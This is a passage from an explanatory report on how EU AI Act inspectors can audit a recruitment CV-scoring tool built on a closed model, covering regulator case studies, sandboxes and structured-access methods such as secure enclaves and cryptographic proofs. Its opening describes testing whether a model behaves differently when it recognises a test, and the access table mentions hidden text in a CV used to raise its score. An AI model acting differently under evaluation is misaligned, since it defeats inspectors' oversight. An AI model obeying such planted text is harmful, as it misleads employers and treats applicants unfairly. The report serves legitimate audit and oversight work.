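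To find out whether the model responds to signs of a test, the inspector can use Hsu and Arnesen's method. Through the firm's API account, the inspector runs the same CVs three times: with the normal prompt, with an added line saying this is a test, and with a line saying the test concerns career breaks. If the scores barely change, recognizing the test probably doesn't affect the result much. If the penalty for career breaks disappears with the last line, the inspector has good reason to distrust any test whose purpose is easy to guess.

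### The least access that can settle each requirement

The access an inspector needs depends on the requirement and on whether the inspector wants to prove a breach or become reasonably confident that there is none. The table applies to the CV tool. Reasonable confidence is never certainty, and for accuracy and discrimination it covers only the kinds of use the inspector sampled.

| AI Act requirement | Least access that can prove a breach | Least access for reasonable confidence in compliance |
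|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | An ordinary account and CVs that recruiters have already judged | The same, plus logs from real use |
| Robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | An ordinary account, for example to see whether hidden text in a CV raises its score | The firm's code and test records; for deliberate attacks on the model, its weights or an evaluation by someone who has them |
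| Acceptable remaining risk of discrimination (Article 9) | An ordinary account and comparable CVs with and without a career break | The same, plus logs from real use and the firm's reasons for accepting any remaining gap |
| A working risk management process (Article 9) | The technical file | The file, dated test records and interviews with staff |
| Data governance (Article 10) | The firm's records of how it chose and checked its data | The fine-tuning and test data; for the model's original training data, if the duty extends that far, information from the US company |
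| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The technical file | The file, plus enough testing to check its main claims |
| Automatic logs (Article 12) | The firm's logs, compared with the inspector's own record of requests | The logs and the code that creates them |
| Clear instructions for employers (Article 13) | The instructions and an ordinary account | The same, plus the firm's full test results |
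| Human oversight (Article 14) | An account with the recruiter's screens | The same, plus the instructions and observation of recruiters at work |

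## What have audit units and regulatory sandboxes achieved without the model?

Several public bodies have examined AI products without inspecting the models inside. The best-documented cases come from data protection authorities, because national authorities could not start enforcing the AI Act until August 2026. Some bodies tested or investigated a product without needing the seller's agreement. Others worked with organisations that volunteered for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for developing or testing a product with a regulator.

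### Companion apps and voting advice

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, published two tests of chatbots in 2025. For the first, it tested nine of the most popular apps offering a virtual friend, therapist or life coach. The checks, which required only an ordinary account, covered whether each app was open about being an AI system, how it answered users who described mental health problems, and what it did when a user was in crisis.

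Most of the apps gave untrustworthy information and some gave dangerous answers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025). They rarely referred users in crisis to professional help, and their Dutch answers were weaker than their English ones. The AP partly blamed this on the underlying language models, which developers had trained mainly on English text, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection*.

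That explanation is plausible, but the apps' answers can't confirm it. The sellers might also have written their system prompts in English, or bought a filter that recognises a suicidal message only in English. The cause hardly matters for the most serious failure, because an app's seller can add a Dutch helpline number, and a rule for when to show it, without changing the model.

The AP didn't name the nine apps, so users couldn't tell which to avoid. The Dutch government responded in an August 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, pointing to the documentation that the AI Act now required from model developers. That documentation might explain the apps' poor Dutch, but it wouldn't make them refer users to a doctor.

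The AP published the second test on 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election. It compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online voting aids that match a user's opinions to the parties' positions. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot the share was over 80%, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). Several parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first.

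The 56% figure needs a baseline, since a chatbot should recommend those two parties to people who agree with them. If the test voters' opinions were spread evenly over 15 parties, two parties should together come first about 13% of the time. The AP used the voting aids as its baseline, which required no information about how the models worked.

The AP warned voters not to rely on chatbots and called on providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt*. A minister later told the Tweede Kamer that, partly because of the report, he had spoken to companies that offer language models about their responsibilities in elections. Neither the warning nor the conversations obliged the companies to change anything.

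All four chatbots came from companies that develop their own models, so a national authority that made similar findings under the AI Act would now have to refer those findings to the AI Office.

### The investigation of Snap's My AI

In February 2023, Snap launched a chatbot called My AI for paying subscribers to its messaging app, Snapchat, and in April it extended the chatbot to all UK users. Snap wrote the interface and the instructions, while OpenAI's GPT technology generated the answers through an API. The CV tool has the same structure, but My AI reached far more people. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023).

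The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to personal data before launching My AI. UK law requires such an assessment when a new use of data is likely to create a high risk to people. The duty falls on the company that decides why and how to use the data, which here was Snap, so the ICO could find a breach without knowing anything about how OpenAI's model worked internally.

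The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how the ICO had to ask Snap repeatedly for the assessment. Snap declined the first, informal request, calling the assessment a "live document". On 19 May 2023, the ICO issued a formal information notice. Snap supplied the current version a week later, then three earlier versions with redactions. It handed over complete copies on 5 June, after the ICO insisted. The ICO issued a second notice to demand the documents that the assessments referred to.

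The ICO learned a good deal about the product from these demands. With each question, Snap sent OpenAI some earlier questions, an indication of whether the user was aged 13 to 17, the user's city if the user had shared their location, and Snap's own guidelines for the chatbot. Snap then checked OpenAI's answer against a list of terms and showed the user an error message if it contained any of them. The ICO also obtained Snap's daily log of problems with My AI's answers, which it cited as evidence that the chatbot handled data about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation. An inspector of the CV tool could ask for a similar log of complaints and faulty scores, which may reveal more than the technical file.

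In October 2023, the ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had broken the law, and proposed to make it stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had produced an adequate assessment, which in practice would have taken the chatbot off the UK market. One reason for the ICO's conclusion was that all four versions of the assessment recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers and marked it as "accepted". By law, Snap should have consulted the ICO before launching a product with such a risk. Snap replied that it had rated the risk as medium and had written "high" by mistake, and an executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO remarked that a supposedly rigorous process had repeated the error four times, but accepted the explanation.

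Snap sent a fifth, much more detailed version in November 2023. It set out step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, did with each message, and it assessed the risks to teenagers separately. The ICO found that this version met the requirements and closed the case in May 2024 without an order. Snap also changed its privacy policy and the notice people see when they first use the chatbot.

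The ICO therefore obtained a better risk assessment from Snap within seven weeks of threatening to stop the product, but it didn't establish whether My AI was safe for teenagers. Snap had concluded, for instance, that people would probably be more cautious about what they told My AI than what they typed into a search engine. The ICO accepted that Snap had considered the question and expressly made no finding on whether the answer was reasonable. A court had earlier held that such an assessment fails if it rests on something demonstrably false or is clearly lacking. An authority can check whether an assessment meets that low standard by reading it, but must also test the product to find out whether the company's conclusions are true.

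The case also points to a legal power that market surveillance authorities lack. Data protection authorities in the UK and the EU can demand information directly from a "processor", a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. The ICO's decision describes OpenAI as Snap's processor, but both notices described in the decision went to Snap, which could answer the ICO's questions. If the US company handles applicants' CVs as a processor for the CV firm or the employer, a data protection authority could ask it what it does with the CVs, how long it keeps them and whether it trains on them. It would be harder to use this power to find out why the model penalises career breaks, except to the extent that this concerns the lawful handling of the applicants' data.

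When the ICO closed the case, it warned other companies to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before bringing products to market (*We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, 2024).

### Technical units that serve other regulators

Few inspectorates can employ a team of data scientists for occasional AI cases. France addressed this in 2020 by founding PEReN, a government unit that lends technical staff to ministries and regulators. PEReN can write the tests and collect the data, but the regulator keeps the legal powers and decides what to do with the results. This arrangement allows one team to reuse its tools in competition, media and data protection cases. PEReN also takes part in research, including work on the fingerprinting method modelled on the game of 20 questions.

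The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency does similar work for the European Commission. The Commission opened it in Seville in 2023, within its Joint Research Centre, to help enforce the Digital Services Act against very large platforms and search engines. Its engineers can usually rely on stronger legal powers than PEReN's can, because the Commission can order these companies to explain their algorithms and give access to them.

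In May 2024, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to order Microsoft to supply internal documents and data about the generative AI features of its search engine, Bing, including a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. The Commission wanted to know about risks such as false answers about elections and the spread of deepfakes. It gave Microsoft ten days to respond and threatened it with fines. As in the Snap case, the Commission sent its demand to the company offering the product. The law requires providers of very large search engines to assess the risks of their own services, so Microsoft couldn't refer the Commission to OpenAI.

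Both units depend on someone else's legal powers, which limits what they can offer an inspector of the CV tool. PEReN's data scientists could design better-matched CVs and run them faster, but they would reach the US company's model through the same account the inspector uses.

### A Norwegian university tries out Copilot

NTNU, a Norwegian university with 9,000 staff and 43,000 students, wanted to know whether it could safely turn on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. It combines a large language model, at that time one of OpenAI's, with a search through every document, email and chat the user can open. In spring 2024, NTNU began examining the question in the regulatory sandbox run by Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority.

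NTNU was a customer, which made it a deployer in the AI Act's terms. It neither developed the model nor sold the product. Microsoft cooperated with NTNU's project and supported a preparatory workshop by a software reseller, but NTNU was the organisation in the sandbox.

The university's staff tried Copilot on three tasks: collecting material for a report, writing the minutes of a meeting and handling cases by email. *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365* (Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues, 2024) found that it worked very well for people who already knew the subject and could spot its mistakes. Copilot could also be used in ways nobody had planned for. A user could ask what mood a named colleague seemed to be in, and Copilot would answer from the colleague's messages. If the user suggested that the colleague was grumpy, Copilot tended to agree.

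During the project, NTNU repeatedly heard that Copilot created no new risk because it used only information that the user could already open. The tests gave NTNU a good counterargument, because Copilot took seconds to read through someone's messages and form a view of their mood, which would take a manager hours. Datatilsynet's *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024) gives a similar example from recruitment. At the University of Oslo, job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments had been open to all employees by mistake. The university argued that few people would have found them. With Copilot, an employee might come across them by asking an innocent question.

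NTNU found all this by using the product. It couldn't answer some of its other questions that way, because they concerned things Microsoft's system did that users couldn't see.

| What NTNU or Datatilsynet could not establish | How they dealt with it |
|---|---|
| How Copilot decides which documents and emails are relevant to a request | Train users to write narrow requests, and restrict what each user can open |
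| Whether Copilot builds profiles of its users | Assume that it very probably does |
| Whether deleting one's own Copilot history also deletes the copy that administrators can search | Consult Microsoft's public documentation, and treat the history as possible monitoring of employees |
| Where Copilot got a statement about a person | Label AI-generated text, and store it with the rest of the case |
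| What Microsoft will change next | Repeat the risk assessment often, and plan how to stop using the product |

Datatilsynet said outsiders can't know exactly how Copilot selects information because the system is a black box and the details are Microsoft's commercial property. Microsoft could remove the second obstacle if it chose to. One of NTNU's eleven main risks was that the university would be unable to respect people's rights to see, correct or delete their data, and NTNU listed missing information from the supplier among the causes.

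Assuming the worst about profiling was sensible for a customer, which can protect people by not using a feature, but an authority can't order a company to stop profiling on the assumption that it probably does so. It can ask the seller to show that it doesn't, and NTNU's list of open questions would be a good basis for that request.

Datatilsynet also excluded some of the hardest questions about the supplier from the sandbox: Microsoft's legal role, cloud services in general and transfers of data outside Europe. This kept the project manageable, but an outside reader could easily mistake the result for a fuller check of Copilot than it was.

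NTNU decided to begin with selected staff rather than introduce Copilot across the university. Datatilsynet concluded that Norwegian organisations could use Copilot, though "not for everyone and not for everything". It advised particular caution in personnel matters. It also thought Microsoft should let customers block Copilot's access to email, which they could not do at the time. Microsoft was not under investigation, so this was only a suggestion.

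Large customers later got further by bargaining. SURF, which buys IT for Dutch universities and research institutes, reported in December 2024 that it had found four high privacy risks in the same product. SURF and the Dutch government's procurement team then negotiated with Microsoft. By September 2025, Microsoft had done enough for SURF to lower two of the four risks to medium, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. The buyers could withhold the business of a whole country's universities, a form of leverage that neither NTNU nor Datatilsynet had used. A ten-person CV firm has no comparable leverage over its supplier, although a group of recruitment firms might.

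### Sandboxes for medical and high-risk products

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for medical devices that use AI. Its first round began in 2024 with five products, at least two of which used language models. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline uses national treatment guidelines to answer clinicians' questions. Philips entered software that drafts the concluding summary of a radiology report.

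Products like these suit a sandbox better than a general assistant does, because testers have something to compare the answers with. If SmartGuideline recommends a dose, testers can look it up in the guideline. A radiologist can read the full report and judge whether the summary leaves out a tumour. Neither check requires the model's weights or training data. Testers can also change the documents the product retrieves and see whether the answer changes, which shows whether the product relies on the guideline or on something the model learned earlier.

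The results hold only until the owner updates the model. Taking part in the Airlock doesn't count as approval, so a manufacturer still has to put its product through the usual assessment before selling it.

Spain began its AI sandbox before most of the AI Act applied, so that companies and officials could practise meeting the requirements. The government selected 12 high-risk systems in April 2025. The companies worked with advisers on duties such as risk management, data governance and human oversight, and Spain published practical guides based on this work in December. The guides can help a firm like the maker of the CV tool write its technical file. They are less useful for learning how a participant coped when its model supplier refused to answer, because general guidance leaves out the details of individual cases.

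The decree that created the Spanish sandbox also allowed developers of foundation models to take part. A sandbox could therefore bring together a product provider, its model supplier and the regulator. But a large model company has little reason to volunteer for a small customer's project, and no sandbox rule lets the authority require it to take part.

### Compulsion and consent compared

The access that an authority gets depends mostly on which company it deals with. In Britain, the ICO used its formal powers to get Snap's prompts, problem log and internal risk assessments. The participant in the Norwegian sandbox was willing to cooperate, but it was a customer and couldn't hand over files that only the seller had. These cases suggest that an authority can see more of a product in an investigation than in a sandbox, although investigations are usually thought to reveal less because the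 company is defending itself.

Each authority also examined a data protection impact assessment and found fault with it. Snap came close to a ban over its first four versions. NTNU had assessed Copilot as a whole instead of particular tasks, and Datatilsynet wrote that the result didn't meet the legal requirements. NTNU faced no penalty and got advice on how to improve, which is what sandbox participants get in return for openness. The difference in treatment was fair, because Snap had already released its chatbot to millions of people, many of them children, while NTNU was still deciding whether to start using Copilot.

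The AI Act shields a company from its administrative fines for breaches in the sandbox if the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but the company remains liable for harm to others. The company also receives a report when it leaves the sandbox, and authorities must view that report favourably when they later assess whether the product complies. A market surveillance inspector should still check that the product uses the same version of the model as it did in the sandbox.

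Firms choose whether to enter a sandbox, so one that suspects its tool penalises career breaks is unlikely to volunteer it, whereas an investigation can start with a rejected applicant's complaint. But a sandbox can catch a problem before anyone is harmed. Datatilsynet published its advice before NTNU had introduced Copilot across the university, and other organisations could use the advice straight away. The ICO, by contrast, issued its final decision on My AI about 15 months after the product launched.

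The authorities did not obtain the model in any of these cases. The British and Dutch authorities didn't need it to reach their findings, because Snap's duty was to assess its risks and the AP was judging answers. In Norway, the missing information was mostly about the software around the model, such as the search that selects documents and the storage of users' histories. A better account from Microsoft would have provided that information, but access to the weights would not have.

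### Who will carry out the inspections?

Marcelin found eight national contact points on the European Commission's list in March 2026. The Commission marks those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting formal adoption. The other five are those of Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

More countries have acted than the list shows. In 2025 Denmark passed a law naming its authorities, and Finland's law took effect in January 2026, but neither is among the eight. It is therefore hard to give a firm total for late 2026. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against a country that fails to designate an authority.

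The eight bodies also have different backgrounds. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre and Luxembourg its data protection commission. Cyprus, Lithuania and Slovenia chose communications regulators, Ireland a government minister, and Spain a new agency for AI. Each country may have several other authorities besides its contact point. Luxembourg's commission already knows how to demand a company's risk assessment, and could use its data protection powers alongside those in the AI Act. A communications regulator may be better at measuring a service from outside, but may never have investigated discrimination in hiring.

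Comparable figures on staff and money are scarce. Member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have adequate resources and what those resources are, but the Act doesn't require them to publish the reports. The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a known budget. Its government planned to give the AP €3.6 million a year from 2026 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms. That has to pay for much more than inspections, including studies of whole sectors. The AP's *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), for example, describes a sharp rise in the use of AI in recruitment, by employers and by applicants.

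The computing for outside tests costs little, as the audits of commercial model services showed. The main expense is paying people to write realistic CVs, grade the results, read the technical file and defend the findings when the company's lawyers reply. The Snap case concerned only two articles of one law, yet it involved two information notices, five versions of an assessment, written submissions and a hearing. A small authority could manage very few such cases a year.

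Two provisions of the AI Act are meant to help. National authorities can ask for support from the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts, and Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures". These would test products at an authority's request, develop new testing methods and give independent technical advice. In effect, they would do for all 27 countries what PEReN does for French regulators. An authority with no data scientists could send its questions about the CV tool to a laboratory that had already tested five others.

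Article 84 sets no date for the designation. The Commission's guide to the national authorities describes cooperation through the European AI Board and existing EU information systems, but names no testing structure. Until a testing structure is working, an authority without technical staff will have to borrow some from a university, a neighbouring country or a unit like PEReN. Article 84 gives the structures no right to access a model, so they would depend on whatever the requesting authority could obtain.

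## How could deeper access be given without handing over the model?

Even with more staff and a shared laboratory, an inspector still could not access the US company's model. The company has good reason to refuse to hand over a copy, because anyone with the weights could run the model without paying. Structured access is meant to give inspectors deeper access without giving them a copy.

Toby Shevlane set out the idea in 2022, and in 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access outside researchers need to study closed models. Later designs add special hardware or cryptography so that outsiders don't have to trust the developer's account of what happened on its servers.

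| Design | What the authority sends | Where the test runs | What comes back | What the authority must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Test inputs and the version it wants | The model company's servers | Answers, plus extra data such as the probability of each word | That the company runs the agreed version |
| Supervised testing on site | Inspectors with their own tests | The company's computers, at its premises | Results, after the company has checked them for secrets | That the model in the room is the one customers use |
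| Secure hardware | Encrypted tests and a testing program | A sealed area of a chip, often in a cloud data centre | Agreed results and a signed record of what ran | The chip maker, and any code that nobody could inspect |
| Cryptographic proof | Test inputs, or a question about the model or its data | The company's servers | An answer, with a proof of which model produced it | The cryptography, and that the company named the right model |
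| Outside auditor | Questions and instructions | Wherever the auditor has access | A report | The auditor's skill and independence |

### A research API

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outsiders who test models for dangerous abilities:

- **Level 1:** evaluators get black-box access, including to the model's written reasoning and to versions without safety training. They can switch safety filters on and off, and the company discloses its system prompt.
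- **Level 2:** evaluators also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. They can change how it picks among those words and fine-tune it on their own examples.
- **Level 3:** evaluators get the activations and can trace how each part of the model affects its answers. The company also shares its full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of its training data.

The first two levels allow at least 20 working days for testing, and the third allows more. Charnock and colleagues think leading companies are clearly able to provide Level 2 access, and several of these companies have offered parts of it before. They found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box access on a closed model.

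The word probabilities would be the most useful addition for the CV tool. Suppose the model must answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get an interview, and it answers "yes" 62% of the time for a CV without a career break and 58% of the time for the matching CV with one. The inspector would have to submit each CV roughly 4,800 times to measure that gap to within about two percentage points from the answers alone. With the probabilities, one request per CV is enough. More requests are needed if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote, which can vary between requests.

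The US company could object that outsiders have used such probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, records of everything the evaluator does, and non-disclosure agreements. These are reasonable for a public authority, which has to keep secrets anyway.

An inspector also needs the version of the model that scored the applicant, which may no longer be on sale. Storing old weights is cheap, but the company would also have to keep the software that runs them and provide computers for the test. The company would see every test case, as it does when an inspector uses an ordinary account.

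### Testing on the company's premises

Inspectors could examine the model on the company's own machine. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, escorts and accounts that close automatically. An inspector could study the model's activations and take away only the agreed results.

The inspector would still have to check that the engineers had loaded the right model. Companies have cheated on tests before, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. One check is to resubmit CVs from the firm's old logs and see whether the new scores match the logged ones.

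Close access of this kind currently depends on the company's agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership with the institute that includes access to the company's proprietary models. In return, the companies get expert help in finding weaknesses, whereas a national authority with one complaint about recruitment software has much less to offer.

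### How secure hardware works

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations that don't trust each other can use one:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
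2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads and signs the list. This signed list is called an attestation.
3. Each organisation compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, it sends its data in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
4. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the cloud company that owns the machine can't see the model or the tests.
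5. The program runs, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

This works only if both sides know what the program does, but each may want to hide some of its code. Trask and colleagues let either side black out parts of its code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

### What the pilots achieved

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology data set in place of real secrets. With everyone on a call, the process took just over 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

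Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, measured the cost of running a small language model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs such models. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Doing without the GPU made the test about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled that cost. At the measured speeds, 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

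Google DeepMind ran the first such test with real secrets on both sides and announced it in August 2026. It loaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supplied prompts that no model had processed, from a reserve kept by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google presents the method mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into training data.

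The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design is supposed to require. Google's software for running the model contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. An accidental leak was much less likely than through an API, but the test gave weaker protection against a company determined to cheat. An inspector investigating the model's owner should insist on using another company's cloud and having the attestation checked independently.

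The pilot doesn't show that the method works for the largest models, which need many GPUs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls Flash Lite "frontier-class", but the model fitted on one 80-gigabyte GPU. Trask and colleagues list testing across several machines as future work. They quote Nvidia's figure of less than 5% for the slowdown. The main obstacle they report is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

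Enclaves can also show which model a product uses from day to day. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and lets outsiders verify which model, software and system prompt versions are approved. Schnabl and colleagues go further by attaching the audit result to each answer, so a user can check that the audited model produced it. If the CV firm bought such a service, an inspector could tell from the records whether the model had changed since its last test.

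### Proofs that a particular model gave the answer

Cryptographic proofs can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in a chip maker. The model company first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights, which no other weights would match. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from that input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answer itself reveals.

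*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZKAUDIT, a system that can also cover training. The company proves that it trained the model on a committed data set, then answers an auditor's question about the model or the data. The proof cost $0.42 for a rough check of whether a film recommendation system was ranking a title unfairly low, and $10.59 for a more precise one. An audit comparing demographic groups, tested on 1,020 flower photographs as a stand-in for data about people, cost $108. The most expensive audit, which retrained the recommendation system to see how changed inputs affected it, cost $8,456.

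These were small image and recommendation models, and the method reveals the model's architecture. It also can't detect whether someone tampered with the data before the company committed to it. Training proofs for a large language model are still far off, so an inspector couldn't use one to find out what the US company's model learned from its training text.

Proofs of single answers have improved much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it opens only one path through the network's calculations, so each proof checks much less.

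In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a full run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for the 620 submissions in a matched CV test would cost about $40. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would expose the weights, so Sable suits open-weight models.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that hides the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could reveal when a routing service has secretly swapped the model. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model that uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. It needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as an ordinary answer, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference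 prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, lists several limits. FlashProve handles 1,024 tokens at a time, and a job advertisement, a CV and a system prompt together would often be longer. By default, a proof checks only the next token. That could be enough for a tool that asks the model for a single "yes" or "no", provided the model always picks the most probable token, because FlashProve doesn't check random choices.

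Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model has the same most probable next word as the original only 86% of the time. A proof is therefore good evidence about the CV tool only if the US company serves the whole-number version to its customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to avoid this requirement by proving answers from ordinary commercial services, including ones with hidden prompts. One of its demonstrations took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

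A proof identifies the model but doesn't show that it treats applicants fairly, so an inspector would still need the matched CVs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks whose evidence others may need to verify later, and secure hardware where the parties are willing to trust the chip. A disputed inspection fits the case for a zero-knowledge audit, but secure hardware is closer to being usable for a large closed model.

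### Auditors as go-betweens

An authority could send an auditor whom the US company trusts with its secrets. The auditor might spend a week with the model and tell the inspector only whether it penalises career breaks, by how much and in which versions. Authorities already send products to outside laboratories.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that such auditors are practical, because few have the necessary expertise, security and trust from both sides. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) recommends security clearances for people who examine the inside of highly capable models. Clearances would be excessive for a small model that reads CVs, but a CV tool may be built on a model that people worry could help with cyberattacks.

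Ensuring that auditors are independent is harder. Auditors may go easy on the US company if they want it to hire them again or hope to work there. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators of the most capable models on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The criteria cover financial, managerial and operational influence. Evaluation experts from 19 organisations discussed a draft in July 2026.

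Uuk proposed that experts appointed by the Commission itself publicly declare their interests and be barred from joining a model company for 12 months afterwards. Because so few people are qualified, he would ignore past ties until August 2028. After that, he would exclude anyone who had a conflict of interest in the previous year. The European Medicines Agency considers industry employment from the previous three years.

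For the CV tool, the authority should choose and pay the auditor itself. It can also check the auditor's work by including a few CVs for which it already knows the model's outputs.

### A design for the CV tool

The following test combines secure hardware with matched CVs. Nobody has yet run it on a recruitment product.

1. **Fix the model.** The firm's logs show which version scored the applicant in March. The US company retrieves that version, including any fine-tuning it did for the firm, and gives the authority a hash of the weights.
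2. **Fix the firm's part.** The firm hands over the system prompt, scoring guide and settings it used in March. The authority checks them against the logs.
3. **Prepare the tests.** The authority writes 310 pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and adds 50 CVs that the tool scored in March. It shows the US company the program that will compare the scores, but not the CVs.
4. **Load the enclave.** A cloud company with no stake in the case provides the hardware. Both sides check the attestation. The US company then uploads the model, and the authority uploads the tests and the firm's prompt.
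5. **Run the tests.** The program scores every pair once with the firm's prompt and once with a short neutral instruction.
6. **Release the results.** Only the scores, the numbers of the flagged pairs and a signed record of the model, prompt and tests leave the enclave, which then shuts down.

The program flags a pair when only one of its two CVs scores high enough for the shortlist. Suppose the results are as follows.

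| Instruction | Only the CV without a break succeeds | Only the CV with a break succeeds | Gap | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's prompt | 24 pairs | 7 pairs | 5.5 points | 8.3 |
| Neutral instruction | 22 pairs | 8 pairs | 4.5 points | 5.6 |

Both statistics are above 3.84, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either gap. The penalty is almost as large without the firm's prompt, which suggests it comes mainly from the model. If the firm had fine-tuned the model, the inspector would repeat the test on the standard version to see which company's training was responsible. The inspector can also look up the flagged pairs in the authority's own copy of the tests and ask recruiters whether anything else could explain the difference.

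Scoring the 50 old CVs again tests whether the US company loaded the right model. The hash can't show this on its own, because the company supplied it after the complaint. If the new scores match the March ones apart from the usual variation, the company probably loaded the right version. The authority could be more certain if model companies published a hash of every version on the day they released it.

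An inspector has little reason to use an enclave if the US company still sells the March version through its API, because an ordinary account would give much the same scores. An enclave is worthwhile when the version has been withdrawn, when the tests must stay secret, or when the company is likely to dispute which model ran. If the model is too large for one GPU, the authority may have to settle for a research API or an on-site test until someone shows that enclaves work at that size.

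### Secrets, personal data and cost

The US company's first worry will be theft of the model's weights, but the results are far too small to contain them. A score from 0 to 100 holds less than seven bits of information, so one run of 620 scores comes to about half a kilobyte. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up at least 16 gigabytes even when heavily compressed.

An attack on the enclave itself is a more realistic danger. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known methods, including ones that infer secrets from a chip's timing or tamper with its memory. If the US company won't accept that risk, it could host the enclave in its own data centre. The weights would then stay there, and the authority would risk only its test CVs, which it can replace.

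Most of the test CVs are invented, but the 50 old ones belong to real applicants. Removing their names would give little protection, because a list of employers and dates often identifies a person. Inside the enclave, the program can compare the old and new scores without showing the CVs to the US company's staff, and it should release only the differences. The authority still needs a legal basis for using the CVs, and should delete its copies once it no longer needs them for the case.

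The computing would probably cost little compared with the wages of the lawyers and engineers who have to agree on the code. A small authority couldn't afford to negotiate the code from scratch for every complaint. A standard testing program that the main model companies had already approved would remove much of this work, and a Union testing structure could maintain it for all 27 countries. In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

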